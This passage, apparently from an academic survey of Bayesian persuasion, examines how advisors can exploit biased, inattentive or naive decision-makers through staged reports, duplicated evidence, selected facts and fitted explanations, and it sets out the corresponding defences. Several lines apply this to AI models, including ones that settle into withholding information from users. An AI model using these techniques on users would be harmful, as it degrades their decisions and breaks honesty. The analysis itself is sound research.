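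Hossain and colleagues also trained neural networks to search for approximate local equilibria, in which no advisor gains much by changing his policy slightly. Some of the outcomes they found were better for the advisors than full disclosure. Providers who improve their models in small steps might therefore settle on policies that still withhold information from the user.

The problem is easier when the user evaluates all the models but uses only one, because she doesn't have to combine their messages. If each model sends a single recommendation and the possible states can be listed, a provider can find its best offer by solving a linear program, as the single advisor described earlier can. A provider she hasn't chosen only has to find an offer that both it and the user prefer to the current one, without working out the whole equilibrium.

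Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes equilibrium play in a highly complex game. They also assume that the user gets the most out of each model and draws the right conclusions from everything she hears. One of their priorities for future work is to find guarantees that don't depend on such implausible computation.

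## Decision-makers who misjudge evidence

Every official so far has applied Bayes' rule without error, which real people often fail to do. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, De Clippel and Zhang (2022) study an advisor who applies the rule correctly and commits to a policy. The decision-maker sees the policy but makes systematic mistakes in interpreting the results.

A decision-maker's mistakes in judging evidence can help or hurt the advisor. If she believes whatever she hears, the advisor can get her to do anything, but no one can persuade her if she never changes her mind. Most biases lie between these extremes, and some protect the decision-maker.

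### From the correct belief to the distorted one

Let q be the correct posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule gives after a message. A biased decision-maker instead holds the belief D(q), where D is her *distortion function*. D may depend on her prior, but for a given prior, messages that lead to the same correct posterior must also lead to the same distorted belief.

One common bias is conservatism, which means changing one's mind in the right direction but not far enough. If the official moves a fraction w of the way from her prior of 0.3 to the correct posterior, then

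$$D(q) = (1-w) \times 0.3 + w\,q$$

Another is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common good projects were before the evidence arrived. The working-paper version, de Clippel and Zhang (2020), cites evidence that judges make this mistake. The usual way to model it is a rule proposed by the economist David Grether in 1980:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

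When α and β both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. A decision-maker neglects base rates if α is below 1, overreacts to evidence if β is above 1, and underreacts to it if β is below 1.

The concave-closure method still works with these biases because the correct posteriors average to the prior, however the official distorts them. The advisor can put the correct posterior on the horizontal axis of his graph and plot above it his payoff from the action she takes when she holds the corresponding distorted belief. He then takes the concave closure as before.

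In the approval example, a bias only moves the step in the graph. An unbiased official approves when the correct posterior reaches 50%. A biased official approves when her distorted belief reaches 50%, which may happen at a different correct posterior, t. The advisor then gets 30/t approvals in 100 (with t as a fraction), the same number as under a binding standard of t.

A report that contains no information can also have a different effect from no report. An official who neglects base rates may change her mind after reading one, because it prompts her to reconsider and she underweights her prior when she does. De Clippel and Zhang therefore measure the advisor's gain against what he would get by sending no report.

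### Two biases in the approval example

Suppose first that the official neglects base rates, with α at 0.5 and β at 1. Her prior odds are 3/7, or about 0.43, and she uses their square root, 0.65. If the advisor recommends every good project and a share x of the bad ones, a recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1/x. She approves if

$$0.65 \times \frac{1}{x} \ge 1$$

so he can set x at about 0.65. He recommends 30 good projects and 46 bad ones, and she approves all 76. She is right about the 30 good projects and the 24 bad ones he exposes, 54 in all. She would have been right about 70 if she had never met him.

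Suppose she is conservative and moves only halfway from her prior of 0.3 to the correct posterior, q. She approves if 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5q ≥ 0.5, which requires q ≥ 0.7. The advisor can add only 13 bad projects to the 30 good ones, so she approves 43 projects and judges 87 correctly.

| The official | Correct posterior at which she approves | Approved | Bad projects approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
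| No bias | 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Neglects base rates | 40% | 76 | 46 | 54 |
| Moves halfway | 70% | 43 | 13 | 87 |

Given her payoffs, the official should approve a project if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. Base-rate neglect makes her approve at 40%, so the advisor supplies evidence that leaves her worse off than no evidence would. Conservatism makes her require 70%, which the advisor then has to meet, so it has the same effect as the binding standard in the section on her defences. She needs no statute or countersigning colleague to hold her to that standard, because she doesn't know she is being strict.

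Which bias protects the official depends on her prior. Base-rate neglect pulls beliefs towards even odds. If her prior is 30%, below the level at which she approves, the pull raises her belief and helps an advisor who wants approval. But if 70% of projects are good and she approves only at 90%, because bad approvals are very harmful, the same neglect lowers her belief, and the advisor's recommendations to approve must be right 93% of the time.

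Conservatism also stops protecting her if it goes too far:

| How far she moves towards the correct posterior | Approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All the way | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 43 | 87 |
| 40% | 38 | 93 |
| 2/7 (about 29%) | 30 | 100 |
| Less than 2/7 | 0 | 70 |

If she moves only 2/7 of the way from her prior to the Bayesian belief, only conclusive evidence will bring her to 50%, so the advisor tells her everything. If she moves any less, no single report can persuade her and she always rejects.

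### Why conservative people still can't lose

*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) proves that the no-harm guarantee for rational people also holds for anyone who moves a fixed fraction of the way from their prior belief to the correct posterior.

A decision-maker who underreacts to evidence switches from her default action too rarely, but when a message does make her switch, the new action is at least as good as the default. The advantage of switching is a linear function of belief. It is zero or negative at her prior, where the default was her best action, and zero or positive at her new belief, where she chose to switch. The correct posterior lies further along the line from her prior through her new belief, so the true advantage is at least as large as she thinks.

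The argument fails for base-rate neglect because the decision-maker's belief overshoots the correct posterior. When the correct posterior is 40%, she believes 50%, but at 40% approving is still worse than not approving.

De Clippel and Zhang return to the firm that designs a product trial and find a case in which a bias gives the consumer the best possible outcome. In the earlier example, values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the alternative is worth 0.7, and an unbiased consumer buys when the value is above 0.4 and gains nothing from the trial. If a biased consumer moves her estimate only 4/7 of the way from the prior average of 0.5 to the correct one, the firm must recommend products that average 0.85 to raise her estimate to 0.7. Its trial therefore has to separate products worth more than 0.7 from the rest. She then buys exactly when she should, and her average payoff rises from 0.7 to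 0.745, as high as if the trial had revealed the exact value.

A bias in the product's favour has the opposite effect. Suppose her estimate always gives one-fifth weight to an impression that the product is worth 0.9. The firm can then sell to everyone with a value above 0.3, and her average payoff falls to 0.665, less than she would get by ignoring the trial.

An advisor sometimes prefers a conservative audience to an unbiased one. In another of de Clippel and Zhang's examples, a manager may assign a new venture to Abe, to Bob or to nobody, and Abe gathers the evidence on whether conditions are good. He gains 1 from running the venture in good conditions and loses 2 in bad ones. The manager gives the job to Bob if she becomes more than 80% sure that conditions are good, so Abe has to keep his evidence from pushing her past that point. If she moves only nine-tenths of the way from her prior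 to the correct posterior, evidence that justifies 83% confidence raises hers only to 80%. Abe can then provide stronger evidence and still get the job. His average payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.3 because he takes on fewer ventures that fail.

De Clippel and Zhang prove that this ambiguity is general. For any two different distortion functions that never send two correct posteriors to the same belief, some advisor does better against the first and another does better against the second. The functions can be ranked only for narrower groups of advisors. Advisors who care only about the action, like the one in the approval example, never do better against a more conservative person.

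### Which mistakes the method covers

A bias has a distortion function exactly when the decision-maker's belief after a message depends only on her prior and the message's relative likelihood across states. A message that appears on 80% of good files and 20% of bad ones must affect her belief in the same way as one that appears on 40% and 10%. Neither the message's wording nor the other messages she might have received can make a difference.

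Conservatism, all versions of Grether's rule, some models of wishful thinking, and the tendency to overweight small probabilities when making a choice all pass this test. Someone who reads each section of a report separately and averages the conclusions fails it, because her belief depends on how the advisor divides up the evidence. Someone who counts repeated evidence twice also fails. The method doesn't cover Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag's model of confirmation bias either, because people in that model sometimes misread contrary evidence as supporting what they already think, so one message can lead to two different beliefs.

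The approach owes a good deal to Ricardo Alonso and Odilon Câmara's *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (2016), which concerns an advisor and a decision-maker who both apply Bayes' rule but start from different priors. In that case,

her odds = his odds × (her prior odds ÷ his prior odds)

This is a distortion function, and de Clippel and Zhang point out that their formula for the case is the same as Alonso and Câmara's. After any single report, the official who neglects base rates holds the same belief as an unbiased official who started out thinking that 40% of projects were good. An advisor can therefore treat a reasoning error and a disagreement about the facts in the same way. Whether his advice harms her depends on whose prior is correct.

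In the original theory, where the decision-maker is rational, an advisor loses nothing by replacing a detailed report with a bare recommendation, but with a biased decision-maker he may need the detail. Suppose a project would benefit the north, benefit the south or be useless, each with probability 1/3, and an official approves it if she puts the chance that it is useless at 25% or less. The advisor's report names the region that would benefit, or a random one of the two if the project is useless. After "north", the correct chance that the project is useless is still 1/3. But an official who overreacts, with β at 2, squares the likelihoods of 1 and 1/2 and puts the chance at 1/5, so she approves. She does the same after "south". If the advisor instead writes only "approve" on every file, she learns nothing, still puts the chance at 1/3 and rejects every project.

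De Clippel and Zhang show that bare recommendations are always enough if the distortion function maps straight lines to straight lines, as it does under conservatism and base-rate neglect. With only two states, recommendations are enough if the decision-maker's belief rises whenever the correct posterior rises, so they are enough in the approval example.

### Releasing evidence in stages

A Bayesian reaches the same belief whether she reads two reports together or a week apart. Many biased people reach different beliefs in the two cases, so an advisor can also influence them through the timing of the reports. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) studies an advisor who releases evidence in two or more steps to someone who updates after each step and acts only at the end.

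In Kobayashi's version of the prosecutor and judge, staging helps the prosecutor whenever the judge neglects base rates. In the approval example, the advisor can begin with an empty report. The official takes the square root of her prior odds, so her belief drifts from 30% to 40% although she has learned nothing. She then treats 40% as her new base rate and neglects that in turn when the real report arrives. Each empty report moves her closer to 50%, where she is willing to approve:

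| Empty reports before the real one | Her belief before the real one | Approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 76 | 54 |
| 1 | 40% | 87 | 43 |
| 2 | 45% | 93 | 37 |
| 4 | 49% | 98 | 32 |

With enough steps, the advisor can get as close as he likes to 100 approvals, whatever the decision-maker's prior. This works only if she starts afresh at every step and reconsiders even when a report is empty. Someone who noticed that the first four reports contained no information would presumably stop doing so. Kobayashi accepts that such extreme outcomes can seem unnatural and suggests that a modeller may need to limit the number of steps or choose a different rule.

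Kobayashi's main theorem states that releasing evidence in stages rather than all at once is irrelevant in every persuasion problem if and only if the decision-maker's bias is *divisible*, meaning that she reaches the same belief whether she processes two messages together or one after the other. The theorem assumes some technical regularity and that conclusive evidence leaves her with the same belief whatever she thought before. Martin Cripps introduced divisibility in 2018.

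An official who squares every likelihood ratio has a divisible bias, because squaring two ratios and multiplying them gives the same result as multiplying them and then squaring. So two people can be equally easy to mislead with a single report and yet differ in how they respond to a series:

| Her mistake | Approved after one report | Right decisions | Does staging help the advisor? |
|---|---|---|---|
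| Takes the square root of her prior odds | 76 | 54 | Yes |
| Squares every likelihood ratio | 76 | 54 | No |
| Moves halfway to the correct posterior | 43 | 87 | Yes |
| Takes the square root of every likelihood ratio | 43 | 87 | No |

*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) looks more closely at biases like the one in the third row. It assumes that the decision-maker never completely rules out any state, and that repeatedly hearing the same evidence eventually brings her to the correct belief. The advisor may use any finite number of steps and can decide after each result whether to continue.

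One of three reasons the advisor gains from staging his reports is that repetition can take the decision-maker to beliefs that a single report can't produce. Suppose she moves only a quarter of the way to the correct belief after each report. One accurate report that a project is good takes her from 30% to 48%, so she still rejects it, but a second takes her to 61%, and she approves. Staging also helps her in this case, because she now approves the 30 good projects in every 100 and rejects the rest.

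The second reason is that a rejection is never final. After the best single report, the halfway official has rejected 57 projects that are certainly bad, but she still gives each a 15% chance of being good. The advisor can order another test of these projects that every good project and only 3% of bad ones would pass. A pass should raise her belief from 15% to 85%. She moves only halfway, to 50%, but that is enough for her to approve. The advisor gains about two more approvals, both of bad projects. The no-harm proof doesn't cover them because it applies only to a single report.

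Third, once the advisor and the decision-maker disagree, her beliefs no longer have to average to the prior, so persuasion can work even where it previously had no effect. An earlier section described an official who gives each project a share of its budget equal to her belief, so that no review could change total spending from 30 full budgets. Suppose she moves her belief only halfway to what each report supports. The advisor can report accurately on every project, then repeat the good news until she is nearly certain of it. If the advisor says nothing further about the bad projects, her belief in them stays at 15%, and total spending approaches 40.5 budgets. Azrieli and Das prove that such gains are always available when the advisor's payoff is linear in her belief and the bias meets a further condition on its direction, as conservatism does.

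When the decision is yes-or-no and the advisor cares only about the action, releasing information in stages helps if and only if no information policy can push all the decision-maker's possible beliefs to the same side of her prior (with more than two states, the prior must be some average of those beliefs). Conservative people always meet this condition.

Even so, Azrieli and Das stress that the advisor's power over people of this kind stays limited, however long the sequence. In the approval example, he can't get more than 60 approvals from any conservative official. When a project is bad, a Bayesian's odds that it is good don't rise on average, and moving only part of the way to the Bayesian belief, as a conservative official does, makes the average lower still. Her odds start at 3/7 and must reach 1 before she approves, so she can approve at most 3/7 of the bad projects. Staging can therefore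 weaken the protection that conservatism gives her, but it can't make her approve more projects than an unbiased official would.

### Does the advisor have to know the bias?

These calculations assume that the advisor can tailor his policy to the official's mistake, but he may not know what it is. If he takes the halfway official for a Bayesian, his usual recommendations leave her only 40% sure that a project is good, and she rejects everything. If he takes the official who neglects base rates for a Bayesian, she approves the usual 60 projects. She is then right about 70 projects, counting those she rejects, so her bias does her no harm.

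De Clippel and Zhang show that an advisor who is unsure of the official's bias can average his payoff over the biases he thinks possible and then apply the same method. Suppose he thinks the official is equally likely to be unbiased, to neglect base rates or to move halfway. Tailoring his evidence to an official who neglects base rates would win 76 approvals, but only a third of the time, for an average of 25. Tailoring it to an unbiased official would win an average of 40, because an official who moves halfway would refuse. His best choice is to tailor it to the official who moves halfway, which wins 43 approvals from all three. Even an official who neglects base rates then decides correctly 87 times in 100, so she is safer when the advisor can't tell her from a more cautious official.

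If the same official decides many similar cases, however, the advisor can learn her bias from her actions. Pan and colleagues study an advisor who knows the official's prior and payoffs. He also knows that she moves a fixed fraction of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, but he doesn't know the fraction and sees only her actions. Their examples include AI assistants and an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud, where some merchants take the warnings seriously and others discount them.

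Pan and colleagues improve on repeatedly halving the range of possible fractions by using the fact that one kind of error hurts the advisor more than the other. If his evidence is slightly stronger than the decision-maker needs, she still approves, and he loses only a few bad projects he could have added. If it is slightly too weak, she refuses and he loses the approval. So he starts with evidence strong enough for anyone who can be persuaded and weakens it in steps until she refuses. He then returns to the last level she accepted and repeats the process with much smaller steps, squaring the step size each time: 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256.

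With the halfway official, this method needs 13 recommendations, four of which she refuses, to come within 0.2 approvals per 100 of the most the advisor could get. Pan and colleagues measure the advisor's loss by *regret*, the total payoff he gives up compared with an advisor who knew the bias from the start. Over T rounds, regret grows only in proportion to log log T, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate. In the yes-or-no case, a million files require at most six stages of ever-finer steps, and a trillion require at most seven. The same rate holds for any finite number of states and actions, although the constant multiplying it depends on the problem and on her bias.

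A decision-maker who misjudges evidence may end up better or worse off when the advisor learns of her bias. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the state is favourable with probability 10%, and she can do nothing, take a modest action or take an extreme one, which the advisor likes best. Suppose her belief moves only a fifth of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. An advisor who thinks she is unbiased aims for the extreme action, but the evidence doesn't change what she does, so she gains nothing. An advisor who knows her bias settles for the modest action and has to give her strong evidence for it, so she gains 0.33. If her belief moves a third of the way instead, the mistaken advisor's evidence is stronger than she needs to take the modest action, and she gains 0.30. The informed advisor gives her just enough evidence to take it, and she gains 0.25.

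The speed of learning depends on the official's bias staying the same and on her treating each case separately. Pan and colleagues leave other kinds of bias, and noisy observations of her actions, for future work. In a yes-or-no decision with two states, the advisor only has to find the correct posterior at which she approves, so the same cautious search should also work for base-rate neglect. But if she realised that he was searching for this threshold, she could refuse some recommendations she would rather accept. He would then conclude that she needed stronger evidence and supply it from then on.

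## Limited attention, double counting and supplied explanations

The officials in the previous section drew the wrong conclusion from a single report. An advisor can also mislead an official who interprets each report correctly. She may not read all of a report, or may not ask why he showed her one fact and left out another. She may count the same evidence twice, or accept his explanation of facts that everyone can see.

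### When reading takes effort

Under the advisor's best policy in the approval example, the official gains nothing from his recommendations. If reading a file takes any effort, she does better to leave it unopened and reject the project, and he gets no approvals. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (2024) distinguishes the extensive margin of persuasion, which is getting her to pay attention, from the intensive margin, which is influencing her action once she does.

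Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to her and the effort of reading a file subtracts 0.1. The advisor has to make reading worth the effort, so he recommends only 20 bad projects along with the 30 good ones. She reads every file, approves 50 projects and is right about 80, ten more than she would be without reading. Those ten only offset the effort, so she is no better off overall. If reading a file subtracted more than 0.3, she wouldn't open even a perfectly accurate one.

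*Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021) studies a reader who chooses how closely to read an advisor's message, not just whether to read it. She is *rationally inattentive*, meaning that she weighs the value of noticing more against the effort, so she sometimes misperceives the message. The advisor can no longer rely on a bare recommendation, because she would sometimes ignore it. Bloedel and Segal find that he tends to disclose more when attention takes her more effort.

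### Why a well-meaning advisor may withhold detail

An advisor who shares the decision-maker's aims would tell her everything if she were fully attentive. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) shows that when attention takes effort, he may do better to hold something back, provided he cares about the quality of her decisions and not about her effort. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) uses the example of a teacher preparing a student for an exam. The right answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may give any number from −1 to 1, and loses the square of her error.

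Suppose there are 30 questions, ten of each kind. The student's effort on a question costs her κ times the squared distance between her beliefs before and after studying it, where a belief is a list of three probabilities. She will bother to tell two neighbouring groups of questions apart only if

$$(\text{difference between her answers})^2 \ge \kappa \times (\text{distance between her beliefs})^2$$

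Let κ be 0.64. If the teacher shows her every answer exactly, telling an uncertain question from a true one changes her answer by 1. This is less than the right-hand side, 0.64 × 2 = 1.28, so the distinction isn't worth the effort. She learns only which way each question leans, lets the uncertain ones fall on either side, and answers 2/3 or −2/3. Her average squared error is 0.22.

Now suppose the teacher presents one true question and one false one as uncertain. This makes the uncertain group slightly more like the other two, so the right-hand side falls to 0.64 × 1.54 = 0.99, and she keeps all three groups apart. She gets two questions wrong by 1 each and the other 28 right, for an average error of 0.07. If κ were 1, he would have to disguise so many answers that this method would no longer help. He would do better to exaggerate, for example by grouping all the uncertain questions with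 the true ones, which gives an average error of 0.17.

The student would have preferred the exact answers, because her combined loss from error and effort would have been 0.36 per question, compared with 0.42 under the teacher's version. His version makes her work harder than she wanted to, and she performs better as a result.

Withholding information helps only under certain conditions. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that full information is always best when there is a single issue, such as whether a project is good or bad, so a well-meaning advisor in the approval example should still tell the official everything. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, add that full disclosure is also best if the reader has a fixed amount of attention. The advisor can gain from withholding only when the reader might choose to give less attention than the advisor would like.

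In Bloedel and Segal's yes-or-no model, a well-meaning advisor gives the decision-maker a plain recommendation when the right choice is clear-cut and much is at stake, and full detail when the choice is close. He must commit to this policy in advance. Otherwise, he would exaggerate the stakes to get her attention, and she would learn to trust, at most, what he says about which action is better.

### Detail as a distraction

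An advisor with his own aims may add detail to exploit the reader's inattention. Bloedel, in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, describes an online retailer that wants sales whatever the quality of the product. It does best to publish distracting detail about the poor products that an attentive shopper would refuse, which makes shoppers more likely to buy them. A plain "not recommended" would be hard to miss, but someone who skims twenty specifications will mistake some poor products for good ones. Depending on what makes reading difficult, even a change of font or colour can matter.

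You therefore can't tell an advisor's motive from the length of his report, since an ally may shorten it and a salesman may lengthen it. A more informative test is to give one group of readers the advisor's version and another group everything he knows, then compare their decisions. If the advisor is an ally, the first group should decide at least as well as the second. If he is trying to distract them, they should decide worse.

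Distraction can leave a rationally inattentive reader worse off than a plain report would, but not worse off than no report, because she can ignore the report. She can avoid most of the harm by having someone with no stake in the decision read the whole file and condense it. The advisor would still choose what evidence the file contains, so in the approval example the reader would be back to 60 approvals and 70 right decisions. Rival advisors are a less certain remedy. In the model of *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019), full disclosure is not an equilibrium between two senders when attention takes little or no effort.

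An honest report can also misdirect the decision-maker's investigation. Chen and colleagues give the example of a clinician who stops looking for mild cases once an AI has found the severe ones. They also show that when there are four or more possible states, advice can cause "attention dilution", in which the decision-maker keeps investigating but shifts her effort from distinctions where a mistake is harmful to ones where it matters less.

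### Facts that someone else has chosen

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that show a busy person a few facts from a long file, such as a job application or a medical record, and leave the judgement to her. Every fact shown is genuine and can be checked. A *sophisticated* reader knows the rule for choosing facts and learns from the choice as well as from the facts. A *naive* reader updates correctly on the facts she sees but treats the choice as if it were unrelated to the case.

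The difference can be large even when the algorithm is designed to help. Suppose an applicant either has a certificate (1) or doesn't (0), and has either 0 or 9 years of experience, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm may show only one of these facts, and it shows the certificate entry if the sum of the two numbers is odd and the experience otherwise. A sophisticated reader can always work out both facts. If she sees "certificate: 1", she knows the sum is odd, so the experience must be 0. A naive reader who sees the same entry guesses 4.5 years. The naive reader's average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm had always shown her the experience.

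Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers. The best design for sophisticated readers is also NP-hard to compute, even when the algorithm may show only one fact.

They tested several designs on survey data for 1,521 homes near Minneapolis, using a simulated naive buyer who estimates a home's price and other features. Choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut her loss by more than half compared with showing the same features every time. Her loss was even lower than when she saw all 43 features other than the price, because the algorithm has access to the price and picks the features that bring her estimates closest to the truth. A seller could presumably use the same procedure to move her estimate toward a price he chose.

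Guo and Spiess assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing, and note that a designer with other aims could deceive her by leaving out what matters most. To see how much he could gain in the approval example, suppose engineers have run ten independent tests on each project, and each test comes out favourable for 60% of good projects and 40% of bad ones. The official has time to look at three results, and the advisor picks them. If he picked the tests blindly, three favourable results would mean a 59% chance that the project is good. But he can find three favourable results for 99% of good projects and 83% of bad ones. A naive official, who treats the results as if they were picked blindly, approves 88 of the 100 projects and makes the right decision on only 41 of the 100. A sophisticated official knows that a project with three favourable results has only a 34% chance of being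 good, and rejects them all.

She can protect herself by finding out what he had to choose from. If she asks how many of the ten results were favourable, and approves when at least seven were, she judges 78 projects correctly. If she can't get the total, she can name three tests before he sees any results, and she then judges 72 correctly. When the advisor is an ally, naming the tests in advance puts her at a disadvantage, because he can no longer fit his selection to each case.

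### The same evidence counted four times

Suppose a report is 1.3 times as likely to praise a good project as a bad one. Its praise raises the official's belief that the project is good from 30% to about 36%, so she rejects the project. If she receives four favorable reports and takes them to be independent, she multiplies their likelihood ratios, 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 2.86, which raises her belief to about 55%, and she approves. If all four restate one underlying review, the correct belief is still about 36%.

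This error is called *correlation neglect*. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study an advisor who exploits it. The decision-maker knows exactly how reliable each report is by itself, and her only mistake is to think that the reports are independent. In the 2018 version, Levy and colleagues show that identical copies are the advisor's best choice in the familiar case of a yes-or-no decision. In the approval example, he writes a review that recommends every good project and a share x of the bad ones, then sends it m times. She approves if

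$$\frac{3}{7} \times \left(\frac{1}{x}\right)^m \ge 1$$

| Copies of the review | Bad projects he can recommend (of 70) | Approved | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 46 | 76 | 54 |
| 4 | 57 | 87 | 43 |
| 10 | 64 | 94 | 36 |

With enough copies of a report, the advisor gets almost everything approved. A stricter standard only means that he needs more copies. Under the binding 90% standard, the official judges 97 projects correctly when she receives a single report, but only 67 when she receives four copies and 48 when she receives ten.

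An advisor with more complicated aims needs more than copies. Levy and colleagues give the example of one who always wants the decision-maker to be wrong. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be A or B, and he sends three reports that are each right two-thirds of the time. When the truth is A, half the time all three reports say A, and the other half one says A and two say B. When the reports split, she cancels one A against one B and believes B with probability 2/3 because of the remaining report. The same happens in reverse when the truth is B, so he misleads her half the time. Yet anyone who knew the pattern could always work out the truth from the reports, because the majority is wrong whenever they disagree.

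With ten reports that are each right 60% of the time, he can mislead her in two cases out of three. Levy and colleagues prove that in each state he can bring her belief as close as he likes to any target, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of reports grows. They call this a worst case because it assumes that he can commit to the pattern and send any number of reports, and that she never suspects a connection between them.

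Competition doesn't necessarily correct the error. In *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin study rival political campaigns aimed at voters who neglect correlation, and find that competition increases polarisation among voters at the extremes.

The official can protect herself by tracing each report to its source and counting each source once, without having to distrust any report or know more about the project. Tracing is harder when she can't see the sources, as when she asks several AI assistants the same question and they all draw on the same review. Chen and colleagues mention research on a similar problem, in which people neglect the overlap between an AI's information and their own.

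### Explanations for facts that everyone can see

An advisor who cannot change the facts may still influence how the decision-maker interprets them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) call this model persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. A *model* here is an explanation that specifies how likely the known facts would be in each state. The decision-maker adopts the explanation that makes the facts most probable given her prior, among those she has heard and is willing to consider. She then applies Bayes' rule as if that explanation were true.

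Their main example concerns an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed. She starts by assuming that one success rate applies to all the companies, and that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. On that view, which is correct in the example, the chance of success is 4/7, or 57%. A persuader suggests that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. The chance then becomes 4/5, or 80%.

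The investor compares how well the two explanations fit. A single success rate gives the sequence of two failures and three successes a probability of 1/60, or 1.7%. A fresh start after the second company gives it a probability of 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%. The false explanation fits five times as well, so she adopts it.

It fits better because the persuader chose where to put the break after seeing the results, and the investor doesn't allow for that. If she had put the chance of a break at that point at 10% beforehand, the better fit would raise it to 36%, and her forecast would be about 65%. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's basic model, she assigns no prior probabilities to explanations she hasn't yet heard. They report that their main results stay qualitatively the same when people average over explanations or are more sceptical of biased persuaders.

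This kind of persuasion can leave people worse off on average than if they had kept their own interpretation, so the no-harm guarantee fails. In the online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect into two parts. The first is the value of replacing the person's own explanation with the true one, and the second is the effect of then replacing the true one with the persuader's. The investor's own explanation was already true, so only the second part applies to her, and it harms her.

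### How far the facts limit the explanation

What the decision-maker already believes does restrict the persuader. An explanation that fits the facts well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising facts shouldn't change her mind much. In the approval example, whatever the explanation,

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{facts}) = \frac{0.3 \times P(\text{facts} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{facts})} \le \frac{0.3}{P(\text{facts})}$$

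An explanation that raises the official's belief to 50% can therefore give the facts a probability of at most 60%. Suppose a project's first phase came in on budget, and she thinks this happens with 80% of good projects and 80% of bad ones. The advisor can't persuade her that it distinguishes good projects from bad ones, because every explanation that would win her approval fits the facts worse than her own. Schwartzstein and Sunderam similarly note that nobody can convince a spectator that one successful free throw shows a player is the next LeBron James, because successful free throws are common and players like him are extremely rare.

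The protection weakens as the record gets longer and more erratic. Her own explanation may give a particular sequence of ten mixed results a probability of one in a thousand, so many other explanations can fit the results better. Publishing more data can therefore help the persuader. Hearing the true explanation may not help her either, because the true explanation of random events often fits them badly.

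Rival explanations also protect her, but they don't lead her to the truth. Suppose a second advisor, who wants rejections, tells the official that these exact results were bound to occur whether the project was good or bad. This explanation gives the results a probability of 100%, which no explanation that would win her approval can match. If she is willing to consider it, her belief stays at 30% and she rejects every project, including those where the results were good evidence. She makes 70 right decisions, compared with 100 when opposed advisors controlled the evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition tends to keep the data from changing beliefs in this way, and that even a persuader who wants the listener to hold correct beliefs may have to offer a false explanation that fits the data too well.

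They also find that a persuader does better with separate private messages than with one public message, because an explanation that fits one person's prior may not fit another's. Finding a compelling explanation for each person takes work. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) identifies the need for computing resources, natural or artificial, as a key reason persuasive messages are costly to produce. An advisor who can easily test thousands of explanations against the record would be less constrained by this.

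Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler represent a narrative as a diagram of what causes what. In their model, the public favours hopeful narratives, whereas Schwartzstein and Sunderam's decision-makers favour the explanation that best fits the data.

The most direct defence is to have the advisor state his explanation before the results arrive, as experimental economists now do when they preregister hypotheses. If the investor's own view is correct, an explanation fixed beforehand has at most a one-in-five chance of fitting the results five times as well as hers. When the results are already in, she can ask what the explanation predicts about cases the advisor hasn't seen, and wait to see whether those predictions hold before she adopts it.

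## Evidence on AI systems as persuaders and advisors

The advisor in the approval example can work out his best policy with simple arithmetic, because each project is either good or bad and the official can only approve or reject it. An AI advisor may have to weigh thousands of connected facts and many possible actions. Its power then depends on how good a policy it can find and how people respond to what it tells them.

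### How hard the best policy is to compute

*Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) studies an advisor whose client chooses one of several options. In one example, an investor picks one of two stocks. Each is equally likely to be a low, medium or high type, with short-term returns of 0, slightly more than 1, and 2, respectively. The investor cares only about short-term returns, but her advisor wants her to own a medium-type stock, the only type that does well in the long run.

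If the advisor tells the investor everything, she picks a high-type stock whenever there is one, and ends up with a medium one a third of the time. If he tells her nothing, she also gets a medium stock a third of the time. His best strategy is to recommend the medium stock when exactly one of the two is medium, and otherwise to recommend one at random. She is willing to follow this advice, and she gets a medium stock five times in nine.

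Two stocks with three types give nine possible states, so a computer can list them and find this policy with a linear program. Twenty stocks give about 3.5 billion states. Dughmi and Xu show that the advisor can still find the best policy quickly if the options are independent and all have the same chances of being each type. If the options are independent but have different chances, computing the advisor's maximum payoff is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. They leave open whether a fast method could still produce the right recommendation in each case without calculating that payoff.

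An advisor can get at least 63% of what the best policy would give him by labeling each option "high" or "low" without looking at the others, as long as every option has the same probability of each payoff and no payoff is negative. Several colluding advisors who each see only one option could therefore agree on the labeling rule in advance and apply it without further coordination.

He also has to know the prior. Suppose he estimates from old files that 31% of projects are good, when the true share is 30%. He then recommends 45% of bad projects instead of 43%. A recommended project now has slightly less than a 49% chance of being good, and an official who knows the true share rejects every project he recommends. He could leave a safety margin, but Dughmi and Xu prove that no fixed number of sample cases is enough for every prior if he wants both a payoff near the maximum and recommendations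 that are always best for her. Their fast approximate method, mentioned earlier, therefore produces recommendations that are only nearly the best for her.

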